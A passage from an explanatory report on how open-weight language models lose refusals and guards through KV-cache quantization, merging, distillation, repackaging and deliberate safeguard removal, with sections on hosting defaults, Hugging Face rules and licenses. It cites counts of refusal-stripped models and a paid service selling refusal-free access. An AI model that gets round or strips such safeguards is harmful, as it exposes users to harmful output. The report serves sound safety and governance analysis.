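A host can also quantize a model's running memory, which stores the numbers it has computed for the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with unquantized memory, 73.1% with 4-bit memory and 13.4% with 2-bit memory. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits. Quantizing the memory doesn't change the weights file, so someone who inspected only that file would miss the drop in refusals.

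### When quantization pays

Suppose the earlier marketplace spends $1,000 a day running its main model at 16 bits. If quantization multiplied each GPU's output by six, as in Reflection's test, the marketplace would spend about $167 a day and save $833. Guard B lets 2,000 harmful requests a day through to the main model. If quantization made the model comply with 2.6 percentage points more of them, it would give 52 more harmful answers a day, costing the marketplace $260 at the earlier figure of $5 each. The marketplace would still quantize, because it would save more than that. But a bad quantized copy that complied with 50 percentage points more of the requests would add $5,000 a day in harm, which is more than the saving.

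These numbers combine results from very different models, so they show only the rough scale. Still, they suggest that a deployer has little reason to avoid quantization and a strong reason to repeat the earlier refusal test on the quantized copy. Kaya likewise recommends comparing every copy with its original, because nothing measured in the study predicted which copies would change.

### Merging and distillation

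Merging combines the weights of models that share a design and usually an ancestor. The simplest method averages them, so a weight that is 0.40 in one model and 0.80 in another becomes 0.60. Merging needs no further training, so it costs little to combine, for example, a model that is good at customer service with one that is good at French.

If all the models being merged refuse harmful requests, the merged model often does too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged pairs drawn from five specialised models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Merging a chat model with its own base model is riskier, because the base model has had no refusal training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), the safety scores of such merges on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while their knowledge of hazardous subjects barely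 changed.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could keep two safety skills. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreaks and another to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, then merged them in four ways. The first copy refused 88% of jailbreaks before merging, and the merged models refused 81% to 85%. Accuracy at sorting medical requests fell from 77% to 12.9% or less.

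The refusing copy had far more training data than the other copy, and its weights had moved four to five times as far from the original. When the researchers trained both copies on the same amount of data, the refusing copy refused 77% of jailbreaks by itself, but the merged models refused only 29% to 69%. The sorting skill still did poorly, reaching at most 20%. The test covered only one small model and one pair of skills, but a deployer still can't assume that merging a guard's abilities into the main model will save the cost of a separate guard.

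Choudhary and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that including one misaligned model in a merge can make the merged model unsafe. But the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to use merging to restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. A company that kept the original model might therefore be able to repair a weakened copy without another full training run.

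In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the ways one model on Hugging Face can derive from another. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so if the developer collects only maths solutions and computer code, the student gets few examples of refusal. Distillation also doesn't copy any filter placed around the teacher.

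Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on text from its much larger R1. The distilled model complied with 39% of unsafe requests, compared with at most 18% for each of the other four unmodified models. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from distillation, but it shows that a developer's official release can have weak refusals before anyone else changes it.

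### The guard in a separate file

A separate guard model reads text, so changes to the main model's weights don't affect how it labels a given message. PGuard is an exception because it reads the main model's activations, which quantization shifts. A deployer should test such a detector again after quantizing the model.

A deployer may also quantize the guard itself to save money. Refusal tests are weak evidence about the effect, because a guard chooses a label instead of writing an answer. *Chinese Decision* (2026) presents small models that similarly choose among given options. Their 8-bit copies made the same choice as the originals about 99% of the time, with almost no change in overall accuracy. This is mildly reassuring for 8-bit guards, but the result doesn't cover harmful content or 4-bit copies.

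The greater risk is that people repackage a model without including its safeguard. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with open weights in August 2022. Its release included a safety checker, a separate model that compared each finished image with a list of mostly sexual concepts and replaced any match with a black image. Hugging Face's software ran the checker by default. But the image model's weights also circulated as a single file without the checker, and popular desktop programs loaded that file. Someone who installed one of those programs could lack the checker without having chosen to remove it.

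Common packages for language models also usually leave out the guard model. A GGUF file, for example, normally holds the weights, the vocabulary, some settings and often the chat template. Developers usually publish guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as separate downloads. A retailer that downloads a popular chat model therefore gets the model's refusals automatically, but has to find and install a guard and pay to run it.

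Developers can package a second model with the main one. Reflection released Beam with a 1.9-billion-parameter helper that drafts text for the main model to check, which roughly doubles or triples its writing speed. Developers could include a guard model of that size in the same way. Deployers would have more reason to remove the guard, though, because dropping it saves money, while dropping the helper makes the product slower. Casper and colleagues consider filters very valuable to release alongside open weights. Including one would help deployers who would otherwise never think of adding it.

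Re-uploading a model can drop its instructions as well as its guard. Uploaders to Hugging Face usually write the documentation by hand, and Stalnaker and colleagues cite research showing that most models there have none. If the original page recommends a guard or a system prompt, a re-uploader may leave out that advice, along with the license terms. The next deployer then knows less about how to use the model safely, even if the weights are identical. Sokhansanj adds that third-party copies don't necessarily require the login that some developers demand before a download.

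### Models shared or sold without safeguards

Some people deliberately publish derivatives without safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their refusals had been removed. The site took down one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

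Growth is hard to measure because the count depends on the search terms. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models with one such label, up from about 600 in 2024. But a speaker in the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* had already found about 7,000 by searching for either of two words. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 in September 2025 using a longer list that included "roleplay", which also matches models meant for fiction.

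The labels are broadly accurate. In Sokhansanj's test of 50 unsafe requests, twenty modified models complied with an average of 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance. The most compliant model was a merge that included another modified model.

The 8,608 models Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts made up 61% of the 43.1 million. The creator of one safeguard-removal tool claims 13 million downloads for more than 3,500 models made with it, according to the law firm Akerman.

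Download counts can't show how many people use these models, or for what. A company may download the same file again each time it starts a new cloud machine, while a host that downloads it once can serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face had no figures for 837 of the models Sokhansanj studied, and the counts leave out copies that people share elsewhere. They also don't show whether the person downloading a model was a fraudster, a novelist, a security researcher or someone who tried it once and deleted it.

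Companies now also sell access to models with their refusals removed. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that one such service launched in September 2026 at that price. The seller's page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises it to security testers, moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. The seller also offers a gateway through which customers can set and enforce their own rules, so it is selling some deployers both a model without refusals and a moderation layer to put around it.

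There is little evidence that ordinary deployers use such models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025, and the most common size, about eight billion parameters, suits a home computer with a good graphics card. Both facts suggest that people run these models for themselves, but companies could also be running them on their own servers, and the OpenRouter figure is more than a year old.

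A shop would also save little by using a model with its refusals removed, because refusals add nothing to its computing bill. It would gain only if the original model often refused legitimate customers, as the commercial models did during Hugging Face's investigation, and a shoe retailer rarely has that problem. A retailer is more likely to get such a model by accident, for instance by choosing a merged model whose maker didn't list all the models combined in it.

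## Defaults set by developers, serving software and hosting platforms

A default is the option that applies when the customer does nothing. The model, the software that runs it and the host all have defaults, and these determine whether and how a retailer's product is moderated if the retailer never thinks about it. By changing a default, a developer or host could add a filter to thousands of products without persuading each deployer to install it.

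### Why preset options change choices

Psychologists offer three main explanations for why people tend to keep defaults. Keeping a default takes no effort. People may read it as advice from whoever designed the choice. They may also treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out choice, where the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, uptake rose by an average of 27 percentage points.

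Results varied widely around the average. Ten of the 58 showed no clear effect, and in two, people chose the default option less often. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices, and better when people took them as advice or saw them as the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. It varies much more in real policies. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

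These findings may not carry over to engineers. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. An engineer who spends a week comparing guard models has time to reject a default, but a small firm that sets up a chatbot in an afternoon may never make a deliberate choice about moderation. Evidence from server software is more relevant because the people who install it resemble deployers more than shoppers do.

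### A changed default in server software

Jupyter Notebook lets people write and run code in a web browser, so anyone who can reach an unprotected notebook over the internet can run commands on its owner's machine. In December 2016, the program began generating a random password at installation. For *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues scanned the internet in June 2021 and found 9,549 reachable notebooks, of which 3.3% let anyone in. For Hadoop and Docker, which had kept their insecure defaults, the shares were 60.2% and 73.6%.

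Hadoop and Docker do different jobs from Jupyter Notebook, so that comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the password. The table compares programs of the same kind and omits one notebook program that had only eight reachable copies.

| Kind of software | Share unprotected: safer default | Share unprotected: insecure default |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | Jupyter Notebook 3.3%, Jupyter Lab 3.9% | Zeppelin 7.9% |
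| Tools that build and test code | Jenkins 3.3% | GoCD 6.1% |
| Tools that manage groups of machines | Kubernetes 0.1%, Consul 2.0% | Nomad 59.2%, Hadoop 60.2%, Docker 73.6% |

In the first two groups, machines running software with the safer default were unprotected about half as often as the others. In the third, they were unprotected at most about one-thirtieth as often. A single scan can't prove that the defaults caused these differences, because more careful operators may also prefer safer programs. Still, the safer default had the lower rate in all three groups.

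Operators also tended to leave machines as they were after installation. Karl and colleagues kept checking the 4,221 unprotected machines they had found across all the programs. Four weeks later, more than half were still open, and operators had secured only about 3% while keeping them online.

The new password did not protect every notebook. Some of the unprotected notebooks ran versions from before the change, but many others ran versions released shortly after it, so someone had switched the password off. Users who couldn't open their notebooks had asked for help on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The accepted answer explained how to remove the password but warned that this was very unsafe. The page has had more than 80,000 views.

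After a similar change, newer versions of MongoDB, a database program, accepted connections only from their own machine unless the operator changed a setting. Yet *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (2015) reports that the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found more exposed databases than before. He suggested that people were changing the setting or carrying their old configuration files into the new version. Ollama has the same safe default, yet SentinelLABS found many of its servers open to the internet.

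### What deployers get if they do nothing

Downloaded weights usually come without a guard model, and the most common programs for running them (vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp) don't add one. vLLM suits busy servers, while the other two also suit home computers. All three have traditionally left moderation to other software.

Cloud hosts differ in whether they filter content by default. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a filter that is on by default when customers rent catalog models by the token. On Databricks, customers add a filter for unsafe content by creating a policy.

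| Where the deployer gets the model | If the deployer does nothing | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The model's own refusals, usually without a guard model | Finding, installing and running a guard |
| vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp | No moderation layer | Connecting a separate guard |
| Databricks gateway | No unsafe-content filter | Creating a policy for each model service |
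| Azure, through Microsoft's standard interface | A filter on prompts and answers | Switching it off with one toggle |
| Azure, same models through another interface | No filter | Adding Microsoft's filtering service separately |

The Azure rows come from documentation for the older version of Microsoft's portal, but the newer documentation also describes a default guardrail for models. A large company's Azure administrators can also require minimum guardrails for every model their staff deploy. This could help where the engineers who launch a product don't bear the consequences of its failures.

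Microsoft turns on a filter by default for both OpenAI's closed models and the open-weight models in Azure's catalog. A customer renting an open-weight model could turn the filter off with a toggle. For the closed models, Mohanty (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer whose filter was blocking too much that turning it off required an application with a justification, and that only approved enterprise customers could get permission. A deployer under cost pressure would therefore find it much easier to drop the filter on an open-weight model.

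### Who has to act

A filter's default setting determines whether deployers who want the filter must spend time setting it up or those who don't must spend time removing it. This matters most to small firms, because even a simple installation can cost them more than the filter would save.

The original shoe retailer received 10,000 messages a day, of which 1%, or 100, are harmful. Guard B misses 20 of those and wrongly blocks 99 harmless messages, at a cost of one cent each. Its computing costs are close to zero. If the retailer loses *L* on each harmful message that gets through, the guard saves it

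*daily saving* = 80 × *L* − $0.99

At the earlier figure of 3.5 cents per miss, the guard saves the retailer $1.81 a day, or about $660 a year. If installing it takes an engineer two days and costs $1,000 in total, a retailer that wants its money back within a year won't install it. If the host had already switched the guard on, the retailer would keep it, because it saves money every day.

Suppose also that finding the switch and checking that the chatbot still works costs $60. By the same one-year rule, the retailer would install a missing guard only if each miss cost it more than about 4.7 cents, and would remove an existing one only if each miss cost it less than about one cent. Between those figures, the retailer keeps the default, whether or not that includes a guard.

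The result fits the cheapest-acceptable-safeguard hypothesis if the cost of a safeguard includes staff time. It also means that a survey of which filters deployers run would be a poor measure of how much protection they want, because many would have kept what came with the model.

At the same loss per miss, the larger marketplace would save about $181 a day with guard B and recover the $1,000 in less than a week. Defaults should therefore matter less to large deployers, unless they haven't compared the costs.

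### Where a default fails

Deployers will make the effort to remove a filter that blocks too many legitimate messages. If each mistaken block costs the retailer ten cents instead of one, the retailer loses $7.10 a day by running the guard and recovers the cost of the hour spent switching it off in nine days. Varshney (2025), another moderator on Microsoft's forum, acknowledged that Azure's default filter sometimes blocks legitimate inputs and advised a customer to create a custom filter with different thresholds. Creating a custom filter is better than removing the filter, but it takes more work than using a toggle.

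Billing gives deployers another reason to opt out of filtering. Microsoft may charge separately for it. When the filter blocks a message or an answer, the customer pays for both the check and for using the model. A host that included the filter in its standard price would remove this incentive, although customers who didn't want the filter would then help pay for it.

A weak default can also become the standard. By default, Azure's text filter blocks hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content rated medium severity or higher. It allows content rated low severity, which includes prejudiced views and some offensive language. Many deployers will probably take this setting as expert advice, although Microsoft chose it for a wide range of products, and a children's shoe shop, for example, might want a stricter one.

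Microsoft's default categories for text models also include attempts to get around safeguards and the copying of protected text or code, but not fraud. A polite message asking a customer to "confirm" their card details contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so the filter may well let it through. A retailer could have the filter on and still lack protection against one of its most likely problems.

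A customer could also believe the filter is on when it isn't. An engineer who connects to the same Azure model through a different interface gets no filter unless they add one separately. Switching interfaces is a routine technical choice that doesn't look like a safety decision. A host could prevent this mistake by applying the filter to the model itself, whichever interface the customer uses.

### Guards and staged release in a new framework

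In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published recommendations for open-weight developers in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework acknowledges that anyone with the weights can easily disable an add-on guard model. It still recommends guards because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give deployers a starting point for their own systems. It also lists releasing a safety classifier with the weights as an example of good practice.

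This reasoning applies well to the shoe retailer, which has no wish to disable a guard and would benefit if one came with the model. The guard would delay a determined attacker by perhaps a few minutes. But a guard stored in the same folder as the weights becomes a default only if serving software such as vLLM or Ollama loads it automatically, and no model developer can arrange that alone.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. Developers can release a green-zone model openly with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or staged release, in which access widens gradually, and a red-zone model stays unreleased. Because developers can't withdraw released weights or monitor their use, Tse and colleagues set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also tell developers to judge a model by what a skilled team could make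 it do after fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves with its safeguards intact.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Anthropic, as described earlier, concluded that the same model lacked meaningful safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because a delay gives defenders time to prepare but adds no safeguards to the weights that people eventually download. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it has an interest in presenting the release as careful.

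The framework covers only models near the frontier of ability, and developers can ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already found large differences in safety practice and no common standard for release. It warned that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Most retailers will use models smaller and older than GLM-5.3, and the developers of smaller models would have to decide for themselves whether to include a guard.

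### Shared safety tools

Deployers who want more than the default can use free tools. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit launched in February 2025 with backing from companies including Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, maintains open-source software for moderation teams. Osprey, which began at Discord, applies a company's rules to activity on its service and helps staff investigate abuse. Coop lets human moderators review flagged content. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that follows a written policy, and runs a community where users of such models can share what works.

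These tools cut the cost of building a moderation system, especially for a platform that already employs moderators. They help less at a shop with one part-time engineer, who still has to choose a tool, connect it and write the rules. In the retailer's case, the obstacle was the $1,000 of staff time, since the guard was already almost free. Shared tools would help such a shop more if hosts included them in their standard service, switched on by default.

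### Hugging Face's rules

Hosting platforms also set defaults by deciding which models people can find, what warnings appear and how many steps a download takes. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early test for Hugging Face in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let it post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it or try it on the site.

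Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but at first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added more warnings and turned off the on-site demo and one-click deployment. This would have made the model harder for casual visitors to use while still letting researchers download it. The company later blocked access completely.

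Hugging Face now has content rules that forbid, among other things, illegal material, malicious software, harassment and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. It has not treated a lack of refusals as enough reason to remove a model. It took down the one marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others without refusals. One removal is weak evidence, but it suggests that the company cares more about a model's advertised purpose than its behavior. If so, an uploader could avoid removal by writing a blander description.

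Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, may soon own Hugging Face. In September, it announced an agreement to buy the platform for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he announced no change to the content rules.

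Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia has a reason to keep downloads easy, because it sells more chips when more people run models. It also makes guard models, though, and could attach one to every download page. That might protect many small deployers, but competitors would have grounds to complain if the default guard were always Nvidia's own.

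### The argument over stricter platform rules

One reason for stricter rules is that most people don't remove safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove them once and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. A platform could hinder those users by removing such models or making them harder to find. A few accounts are responsible for most downloads of these models, so a small number of decisions could have a large effect. The framework also describes distribution platforms and deployers as the main parties still able to check who is using a model, because the developer no longer can.

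Open-source developers object that a model can serve many purposes. One user in the argument over GPT-4chan wrote, "A model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale note that the same model could help researchers detect hate speech or help someone harass people. Security researchers need models that answer questions about attacks. Hugging Face's own staff needed one during the July break-in, and a rule that punished permissiveness would make such models scarcer.

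Identity checks would also burden hobbyists and researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and they would give one company, possibly Nvidia, a record of who studies which model. Bans also move models to other sites, as Civitai's did, and a ban by Hugging Face could send them to a site with no rules. Tse and colleagues concede that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative.

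These objections apply more strongly to bans than to labels. Hugging Face could test how often each chat model complies with harmful requests and show the result on the model's page. Judging the answers in the earlier test of 288 requests cost about 27 cents. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the site in July 2025, and judging them all at that rate would cost about $54,000. Running the models to collect their answers would cost far more, and the number of models has grown since then, but Hugging Face could start with the few thousand most popular.

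A label would make models that never refuse slightly easier to find, although uploaders already advertise them. The retailer would benefit more, because it could see that a merged or compressed copy had lost its refusals before putting it in front of customers. Hugging Face could also keep those models available but turn off one-click deployment for them, much as Delangue first proposed for GPT-4chan. This would delay a security researcher by only a few minutes while making a shop in a hurry more likely to pick a different model.

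## Licenses and acceptable-use policies

A developer can't control downloaded weights, but it can set legal terms for using them. A license that required a moderation layer would raise the minimum acceptable safeguard for every deployer who read it and expected consequences for ignoring it. At least one developer has written such a license, but most popular open-weight models come with terms that allow almost any use.

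### How a license could require a safeguard

A license is an owner's permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying or modifying a work, and the owner can attach conditions to it. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed using such conditions to limit what people do with AI models. If a user breaks a condition, the owner can sue for breach of contract or infringement of its intellectual property. Contractor and colleagues warn that an owner who relies on licensing has to be prepared to sue.

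Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* covers several open-weight image generators. Users must either run a content filter against unlawful or infringing images or review the images before sharing them. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include the license. If users break any term, their permission ends automatically and they must stop using the model.

Each new recipient also gets permission directly from Black Forest Labs. Suppose the software company fine-tuned one of these models and gave it to the shoe retailer to try out. Without that direct permission, the retailer's only agreement might be with the software company, which gains nothing by checking whether the retailer runs a filter.

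The retailer would need a paid license to use the model in its shop. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* offer the same choice between filtering and review. Paying customers must also report data such as the number of images they generate, and delete the model when the license ends. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) adds that the company supplies filters with its open-weight models, which saves deployers from having to find their own.

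Neither license sets a minimum recall for filters. The company can require paying customers to use a filter of its choice, but unless it does, a deployer under cost pressure has a reason to pick the cheapest product it could plausibly call a filter.

### What other licenses require

Permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, change and sell a model, as long as redistributed copies include the license text and keep the copyright notices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer can't reliably add an acceptable-use policy to Apache 2.0. The license already grants broad rights and lists every condition on redistribution, so a separate ban on certain uses conflicts with it. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software also rules out licenses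 that forbid particular fields of use.

Responsible AI licenses grant similarly broad rights but forbid a list of uses and require derivatives to carry the same restrictions. BigScience, an international research group, released its BLOOM language model under one. Some companies write their own licenses instead. Meta's Llama license makes an acceptable-use policy part of the agreement.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Developers of open-weight models banned an average of 24.5 uses each, and developers of closed models banned 20. Klyman suggests that one reason may be that a ban has less downside for a developer that can't enforce it against individual users anyway.

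A ban on fraud clearly forbids the retailer from using the model to write scam messages. Whether the retailer must also stop a stranger from doing so depends on the wording. Even if it must, it can usually choose which filter to use, if any.

Under NVIDIA's Open Model License of October 2025, a user's rights end automatically if the user disables or weakens a guardrail "contained in the Model" without a "substantially similar" replacement. This protects a safeguard that comes with the model but doesn't oblige anyone to add one. If a court counted refusals as a guardrail, a software company might lose its rights by accident because training on harmless customer-service data had weakened the model's refusals.

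| License | Limits on use | Is a moderation layer required? | Duties when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | None | No | Include the license text and notices |
| Responsible AI licenses | A list of forbidden uses | Generally no | Apply the same restrictions to derivatives |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | The company's AI ethics terms | Only as a replacement for a guardrail that the user removes | Include the license with the original model |
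| Black Forest Labs, non-commercial | No commercial, military or surveillance use, among others | Yes, unless someone reviews the output | Include the license |
| Black Forest Labs, commercial | Use only inside the customer's own application | Yes, unless someone reviews the output | The customer may not pass the model on |

### The terms on popular models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy. Permissive licenses covered 307 models (61.4%), including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

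The count of policies leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it, so a deployer could read both and never learn of it. Including Qwen would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%. The permissive group includes ten models under an NVIDIA license, some or all of which may have carried the guardrail clause.

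Chae and colleagues also counted safety and governance terms in each model card and compared the counts with downloads. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the counts. The developer's identity predicted the counts better, with Meta and Google using more of these terms than Alibaba did for Qwen. If deployers rewarded good safety documentation, popular models would probably have more of it. But a word count doesn't distinguish a careful test from a vague warning. The sample also contains only popular models, so it can't show whether poor documentation keeps other models from becoming popular.

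### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

Even when a developer restricts the use of a model, a deployer several steps down the chain of derivatives may not find out. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected information on 2,142,823 model repositories, nearly all those public on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, model cards and repository names to identify about 1.03 million links between models and their derivatives, and a program to search license texts for restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or malware. In a sample of 200 licenses that the team had checked separately, the program flagged 91% of the licenses that contained restrictions, and 96% of the licenses it flagged contained them.

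Xu and colleagues followed restricted models through their descendants and measured how many still showed a restriction. The share fell by half every 1.31 steps, where a step is one act of fine-tuning, merging, quantizing or similar. The fitted curve gives

*share still showing a restriction* = 0.5^(*steps* / 1.31)

which is about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Suppose one person fine-tunes a restricted model, another merges it with a second model, and a third quantizes the result. Only about one in five models with that much history would still show a restriction.

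The legal duties may still apply when the text describing them is gone, so a retailer could be using a model under terms it has no practical way to discover. If those terms required a filter, the retailer would fail to install one out of ignorance, and a higher penalty would not change that.

The team also measured how often public information was enough to determine which restrictions applied. It wasn't enough if the license for a model or one of its ancestors was missing, or if a merge combined models with conflicting terms and too little explanation. After one step, an auditor could determine the restrictions for only 38% of descendants. The share rose above half at some points between steps two and four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven.

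Xu and colleagues define a "governance horizon" as the first step at which at least 80% of descendants are impossible to audit, and put it at step seven. With a 60% cut-off, the horizon would be step one, where 62% are already impossible to audit. Most derivatives are only a few steps from the original, so the rate at the first step probably matters more to deployers than the rate at the seventh.

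To see whether other open software loses track of license terms in the same way, the team looked at PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. They started with packages under the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. They then scored the licenses of packages that depended on these, from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through step five.

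The first step was about as damaging for packages as for models, but the later steps did much less harm to packages. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the way people reuse Python code. A package lists the packages it needs in a machine-readable file, and each of those packages keeps its own license. A fine-tuned model is a new set of weights, so whoever uploads it has to state the terms again. The comparison fits this explanation but can't prove it, because an average strictness score and a share of models with visible restrictions measure different things.

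### What better labels could do

Hugging Face could require uploaders to state a model's license terms. Xu and colleagues simulated several rules for models with unknown licenses. Under an inheritance rule, such a model takes on the strictest known terms among its ancestors, which doesn't help when no ancestor has known terms. Under mandatory declaration, a model still inherits terms where it can, but counts as restricted if it has none to inherit. The table shows the average number of steps before at least 80% of descendants become impossible to audit.

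| Share of models with unknown licenses that the rule reaches | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Mandatory declaration works better, but it still has to reach most of the unlabelled models before it helps much. At 75%, the result varied greatly between runs, from 8 steps to more than 30. The simulation also counts any label as a success, even a wrong one. A developer who wanted to allow every use but forgot to say so would have their model marked as restricted. Deployers could also read a correct label and ignore it.

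There is good reason to doubt that people follow license terms closely, because many neglect even the small duties in permissive licenses. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). The full license text was missing from 95.8% of them, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. By comparison, 74.2% of 16,408 GitHub applications had both. When a model had both, the applications that used it kept its copyright notice in only 5.75% of 2,104 cases.

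Copying a text file costs almost nothing, so cost pressure can't explain these omissions. Habit seems a better explanation, since Hugging Face uploaders normally choose a license label for the model card, while GitHub users are used to adding a license file. People who overlook such a simple duty may well overlook a filter requirement too, although a company might take that more seriously than a formality.

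Applications can also hide a restriction that the model's own page still shows. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5% of the model-to-application transitions the study traced, by releasing the application under permissive terms. A retailer that installed such an application would see only the permissive license.

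### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

If a developer learns that the retailer is running its model without a required filter, the developer can sue for copyright infringement only if it owns a copyright in the weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, but an automated process sets a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Henderson and Lemley, argues that developers probably don't own a copyright in their weights and that many use restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable. Chae and colleagues share the doubt but note that no precedent has settled the question.

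The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but it would have to show that the retailer had agreed to the terms. Clicking "I agree" before a download is good evidence of agreement, but a retailer that rents the model from a host may never have seen the model's page. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts are generally skeptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had clear notice of them. A paid license avoids much of this problem because the customer knowingly agrees to it. Black Forest Labs is therefore probably in a stronger position against a paying customer than against someone who found a copy of the free model.

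A developer also has to discover the breach. It can't observe a copy on the retailer's own server, and customers can't see whether a moderation layer is running. The usage reports in Black Forest Labs' paid license don't solve this, because a count of images doesn't show whether anyone filtered them.

Courts have enforced open-source software licenses. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the conditions of such a license as enforceable under copyright law. Jewitt and colleagues also cite a 2024 case in which a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL. Both cases concerned software code, so they don't settle whether a developer has similar rights in weights.

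Developers can act without going to court. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it doesn't say how many, or whether any concerned a missing filter. Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies, so it is hard to know how often deployers face any consequence.

### Whether firms would comply anyway

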